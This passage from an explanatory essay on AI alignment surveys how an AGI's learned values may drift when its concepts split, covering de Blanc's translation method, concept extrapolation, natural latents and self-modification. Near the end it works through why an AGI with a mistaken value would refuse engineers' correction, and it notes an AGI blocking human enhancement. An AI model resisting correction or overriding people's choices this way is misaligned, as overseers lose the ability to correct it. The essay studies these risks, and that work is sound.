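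Finally, a concept can turn out to rest on a mistake. Armstrong says that the air and fire of ancient Greek physics have no real successor, although they still give some correct predictions, such as that a rock thrown into a pond will sink. Suppose a medical machine is built to balance its patients' four humours, and then learns that humours don't exist. No treatment can balance them, so every plan gets the same score if the goal is read literally. The patients' health is an obvious replacement goal, but only because the designers wanted to balance the humours to keep patients healthy.

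An acceptable new concept should usually agree with the old one about familiar cases, but several candidates may do that. One could choose the candidate that the designers would approve of if they knew what the system has since learned, but the designers might disagree, or change their minds depending on the order in which they heard the arguments. Armstrong acknowledges that the problem is circular, because judging whether a concept has extended "well" depends on values that also have to be extended.

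### Translating the value through the old model

De Blanc's method keeps the old value and translates each new situation back into the old terms. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends partly on chance, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. The old value U₀ gives each old state a number. For each new state s, a map φ gives the probability that s corresponds to each old state o. The new value is the average

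U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U₀(o)

To find φ, de Blanc requires that each model can simulate the other. The agent should be able to predict the result of an action by translating its new state into the old model, making the prediction there, and translating the result back with a second map, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. If T contains the probabilities of moving between states after an action and A contains the probabilities of each observation, the requirements are

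T₁ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ φ and A₁ ≈ A₀ φ

together with the same two requirements in the other direction. A search program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence, as small as possible.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers there are five squares. In the best of ten searches, the map matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle square corresponded to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The agent therefore still values only the right end, as most people would expect.

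The result is less obvious if we move the goal. An agent that had wanted to stand on the second square would value the new second square at 1 and the middle one at 0.503. The translation also loses much of what the agent has just learned. If the agent translates the middle square into the old model and back, it gets the middle square back only 28% of the time.

Assigning half the value may be a sensible compromise for a square halfway along a corridor, but not for death. When a surgeon stops a patient's heart for a transplant, the patient has no pulse, like the dead, but is likely to wake up, like the living. De Blanc's method would weigh these similarities by how much they help the two models predict each other. If it classified the patient as half dead, the AGI would treat two transplant operations as being as bad as one killing. The method can't take into account that waking up matters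 more than having a pulse, because it uses only the structure of the models.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large ontologies. It also starts from an ontology that programmers can read, which a trained network does not provide. He considers avoiding the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's raw observations, whose form never changes. He rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent can manipulate what it observes.

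### Keeping several successors open

Armstrong proposes that the system find several ways to extend a concept before it settles on one. Franklin and colleagues call the breakdown of a concept "model splintering" and extending the concept to new conditions "concept extrapolation". They argue that nearly all human concepts outside mathematics refer to bundles of features that usually occur together. When the features stop occurring together, the system should look for an extension that keeps as much of the concept's meaning as possible.

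Ordinary training tends to settle on one feature too early, often the simplest. Franklin and colleagues describe an image classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but actually detected the chest drains doctors use to treat them, so it was useless for finding patients who had not yet been treated.

Armstrong's group built a small test of the alternative. Pictures of smiling people had the word "happy" written on them, and pictures of people who were not smiling had the word "sad", so either the face or the word could explain the labels. When the system is given pictures in which the face and the word don't match, it is supposed to produce both candidate explanations so that someone can choose between them.

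The number of candidates depends on what the system has seen. Armstrong describes pictures that show one zero above another, or one "1" above another. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but any curve in either digit could also distinguish the pictures. If unlabelled pictures then show a zero above a "1", the two digits no longer always match, and they become the useful candidates. Pictures in which only half of a digit had changed would produce different candidates. The system can therefore use new pictures to learn which distinctions it needs to ask about.

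Related methods exist for image and text classifiers. Lee et al., in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a set of classifiers that all fit the labelled data but make different predictions on new inputs, then choose among them using extra information, such as a few new labels. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, also look for several concepts that fit the same data. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an earlier version of ACE in a platform game, where agents trained to collect a coin tend to run to the right-hand end of the level even after the coin is moved. The paper suggests that the approach could become a full solution to learned goals that generalize wrongly, but its evidence comes from one test environment.

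The approach handles the split in the concept of death well. "The heart has stopped" and "the brain has died" give the same answer in every old case but different answers for the patient on the operating table. The system flags that patient's case, and any doctor can resolve it. People, including doctors, would disagree more often about flourishing, so Armstrong also suggests combining the candidates conservatively, for instance by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose flourishing splits into contentment and freedom. One plan scores 100 for contentment and 1 for freedom, and another scores 30 for each. The first plan wins by 101 to 60 if the scores are added, but the second wins by 6.8 to 4.6 if their natural logarithms are added, because a very high score on one no longer makes up for a very low score on the other.

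Combining the candidates conservatively fails when they are opposites. In an interview with Armstrong, Daniel Filan gave the example of a person who wants a high bank balance. In one continuation, they always want it high. In another, they want it low once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point, any plan that satisfies one frustrates the other. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore sudden reversals that have no evidence for them, and he called the conservative combination a placeholder rather than a complete method. But some opposed continuations do have evidence for them. A monk's life of fasting and silence could count as flourishing because he chose it, or as suffering because he is hungry and alone.

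Herd and colleagues note that an instruction such as "Check with me before you do anything I might not like" is hardly easier to interpret than the goal it is meant to protect. The concepts in the instruction can also change as the system learns.

Before a system can ask, something also has to detect that the concept has split. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) offers one measure, called the fragmentation score. It divides the examples into groups and tests whether a concept direction found in one group works in each of the others. The score is the share of these transfers that do no better than a random baseline. Suppose the groups are lives in cities, in villages and in virtual worlds, which gives six transfers. If the direction transfers between cities and villages but not to or from virtual worlds, four of the six fail and the score is 0.67. Small samples can inflate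 the score, because a weak but real transfer may be indistinguishable from chance.

That method requires somebody to choose the groups in advance. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) instead trains a sparse autoencoder on the activity that represents a single concept. Each feature the autoencoder finds is a possible sub-concept, which people can interpret by looking at the examples that activate it most. Engineers could use this method to review the sub-concepts of flourishing after every round of training, but they would still have to decide which ones to value.

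### Variables that another model must contain

For some concepts, a translation provably exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Their models explain what they observe with latent variables, which the agents infer but do not observe. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever variables Bob uses. If it is, anyone who knows Bob's variable can work out hers.

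Take two observations, X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both. Measuring any moderately large portion of the gas gives almost the same temperature. Once you know the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion give you almost no information about those in a distant one.

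The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, that they assign the same probabilities to these observations, and that each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" part holds because everything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable. Each observation is enough to determine Λ, so Λ is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it too. For the "only if" part, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent variable, which the assumptions allow. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so Alice's variable must also be a function of X₂. It therefore satisfies the redundancy condition.

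The result also holds approximately. In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The more common side in the first batch can be predicted from the second batch to within 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines that side to within about 0.12 bits.

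If the old network is Alice and the retrained one is Bob, the theorem gives a condition under which the retrained network must still contain the information needed to recover the old concept. It doesn't show where in the network that information is or guarantee that a linear probe could read it, whereas Roeder and colleagues' theorem gives that guarantee for the last layer.

Death is an example of a concept that can split. Let X₁ be whether a person's heart has stopped for several minutes, and X₂ whether their brain is decaying an hour later. In the old world, either observation was enough to tell whether the person had died, so death was close to a natural latent. Now suppose that surgeons restart one stopped heart in ten. A stopped heart then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the person has died, so redundancy fails. The two networks also no longer agree about the probabilities,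 so the theorem does not apply to them. It still applies to cases on which they agree, such as old medical records, but in those cases the two successors of the concept never differ.

Even a perfect natural latent can be the wrong thing to value. Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent and Armstrong's example of a concept with two successors. The physicist's temperature is the natural latent, because measuring different parts of the gas gives the same value. But a person shivering on a metal bench cares about the other successor, which is how hot or cold something feels.

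Flourishing probably fails the redundancy condition from the start, because knowing one part of it, such as whether someone has close friends, does not tell you the other parts, such as whether they are healthy or free. A new network may still keep the concept, but it could predict the same things equally well without containing a variable from which anyone could recover the concept.

### Hoping for the best

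In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes expects the concept of "human flourishing" to stop matching any coherent group of things as the AGI learns and the world changes. The AGI will then somehow decide what it cares about. Byrnes does not try to control that decision, and he hopes it will turn out well but offers no argument that it will.

When a concept splits, the value may follow whichever part keeps the old activity. Suppose the toy network first uses one number for flourishing and later learns to distinguish contentment from freedom. If it keeps the original number for contentment and uses a second for freedom, the old pointer attaches the value to contentment, but if the numbers are swapped, the value goes to freedom. Both arrangements could predict equally well, so which one the network learns may depend on the order of its training data.

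The opposite problem arises if the AGI refuses to accept a wider concept. Byrnes concedes that an AGI might stop people from becoming "transhumans", people greatly altered by technology, because their lives would match "human flourishing" less well. It might then prevent parents from giving a child an implant that protects against dementia.

### Would the system protect its own value?

Byrnes is more confident that the AGI would not redefine its goal on purpose. If you loved the moon and a villain threatened to destroy it, you would not alter your own mind to believe that "the moon" is a paper disc taped to your ceiling. His argument has four premises:

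1. Altering one's own mind is complicated, so an agent would do it only as part of a plan.
2. A plan is a thought, and the agent's value function scores it like any other thought.
3. The agent makes this judgement with its present values, not with the values it would have afterwards.
4. By its present values, the plan leads to a bad result.

Suppose the moon has value 10 and a paper disc has value 0. After the alteration, the agent would look at the disc and assign it a value of 10. But by its present values, a future with a disc and no moon is worth 0, so it rejects the plan.

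*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) reaches a similar conclusion for rational agents in general, that letting an agent modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function.

Real agents may not meet those conditions. Herd and colleagues argue that predicting the full results of every thought would take far too much computation. People often take a shortcut and value an idea by how rewarding similar ideas have been, so "a new source of pleasure" can seem attractive before they have worked out its consequences. An AGI that used such shortcuts might start on a plan to alter itself without comparing the moon with the disc. Herd and colleagues suggest allowing shortcuts for choosing thoughts but requiring a full prediction before any action.

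The last premise has exceptions too. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that changing its utility function could help an AGI bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. An AGI that loved the moon might make itself indifferent to threats against the moon, and its present values would favour the change because nobody would then have a reason to threaten the moon.

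A more serious limitation is that the argument does not cover drift from ordinary learning, where an AGI has no plan to judge. To resist such drift, it would have to predict how each new piece of knowledge would alter its concepts and avoid learning anything that would change them. For example, it might refuse to learn about the minds of cows, which would protect its concept of pets but keep it ignorant.

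The argument also applies to an agent whose pointer is already wrong, so a system with a stale value might resist the next refit. Suppose an AGI has mistaken the paper disc for the moon and gives the disc a value of 10. Engineers offer to correct it. If it refuses, it expects a 99% chance of keeping the disc safe, which is worth 9.9. If it accepts, it will guard the real moon and probably neglect the disc, which then has perhaps a 20% chance of surviving, worth 2. By its present values, the AGI should refuse. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, warns that most values would lead an agent to prevent any further change to them. He expects the problem to be worse when the agent learns while it is operating, because its present values then influence the process that is supposed to correct them.

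Armstrong's later approach could avoid this if the AGI treats its goal as something it is still learning. Suppose it thinks the disc and the moon are equally likely to be what it should protect. Guarding only the disc is then worth 5 on average, while asking first and guarding the right one is worth nearly 10, so the AGI has a reason to ask and to accept the answer. It would have no reason to ask if it were certain about the disc. The AGI must also count the real moon among the candidates and treat what people tell it as evidence.

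### What each remedy takes for granted

Refitting, realignment maps, anchors, freezing and consistency losses all treat something as fixed, and that choice determines which version of a concept counts as right. Suppose a pointer attaches value to the concept of pets, and further training makes the network represent cows in almost the same way as dogs and cats.

| Remedy | Are cows now pets? | What the engineers have assumed |
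|---|---|---|
| Refitting on old labels that include no cows | Probably yes | The new network groups animals correctly |
| Refitting with cows labelled | As labelled | The reviewers are right about cows |
| Flexible realignment map, with cows among the stored inputs | No, if the new network still distinguishes them | The old network grouped animals correctly |
| Anchors passed through the new network | Probably yes | The anchors still mean what they did |
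| Freezing every layer up to the pointer | No | The old concept should never change |
| Strong consistency loss on inputs that include cows | No | The old answers about cows were right |

The remedies that keep cows out are right if pets deserve protection because people live with them, but they preserve a mistake if pets deserve it because they can suffer, as cows can too. The network's activity doesn't show which reason the designers had in mind.

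Engineers could store a reason with each example. If they noted that a dog counts because it can suffer, later reviewers would know whether cows count too. The note would help less if the AGI then learned that insects feel something that resembles pain in only some ways, because the concept of suffering would itself have split.

Even measuring whether a repair has worked requires deciding what the concept covers. Duan could calculate how much of a probe's lost performance was recovered by refitting because the same requests counted as harmful before and after each update. If reviewers had changed their minds about some of those requests in the meantime, the same probe reading the same activity would have received a different score.
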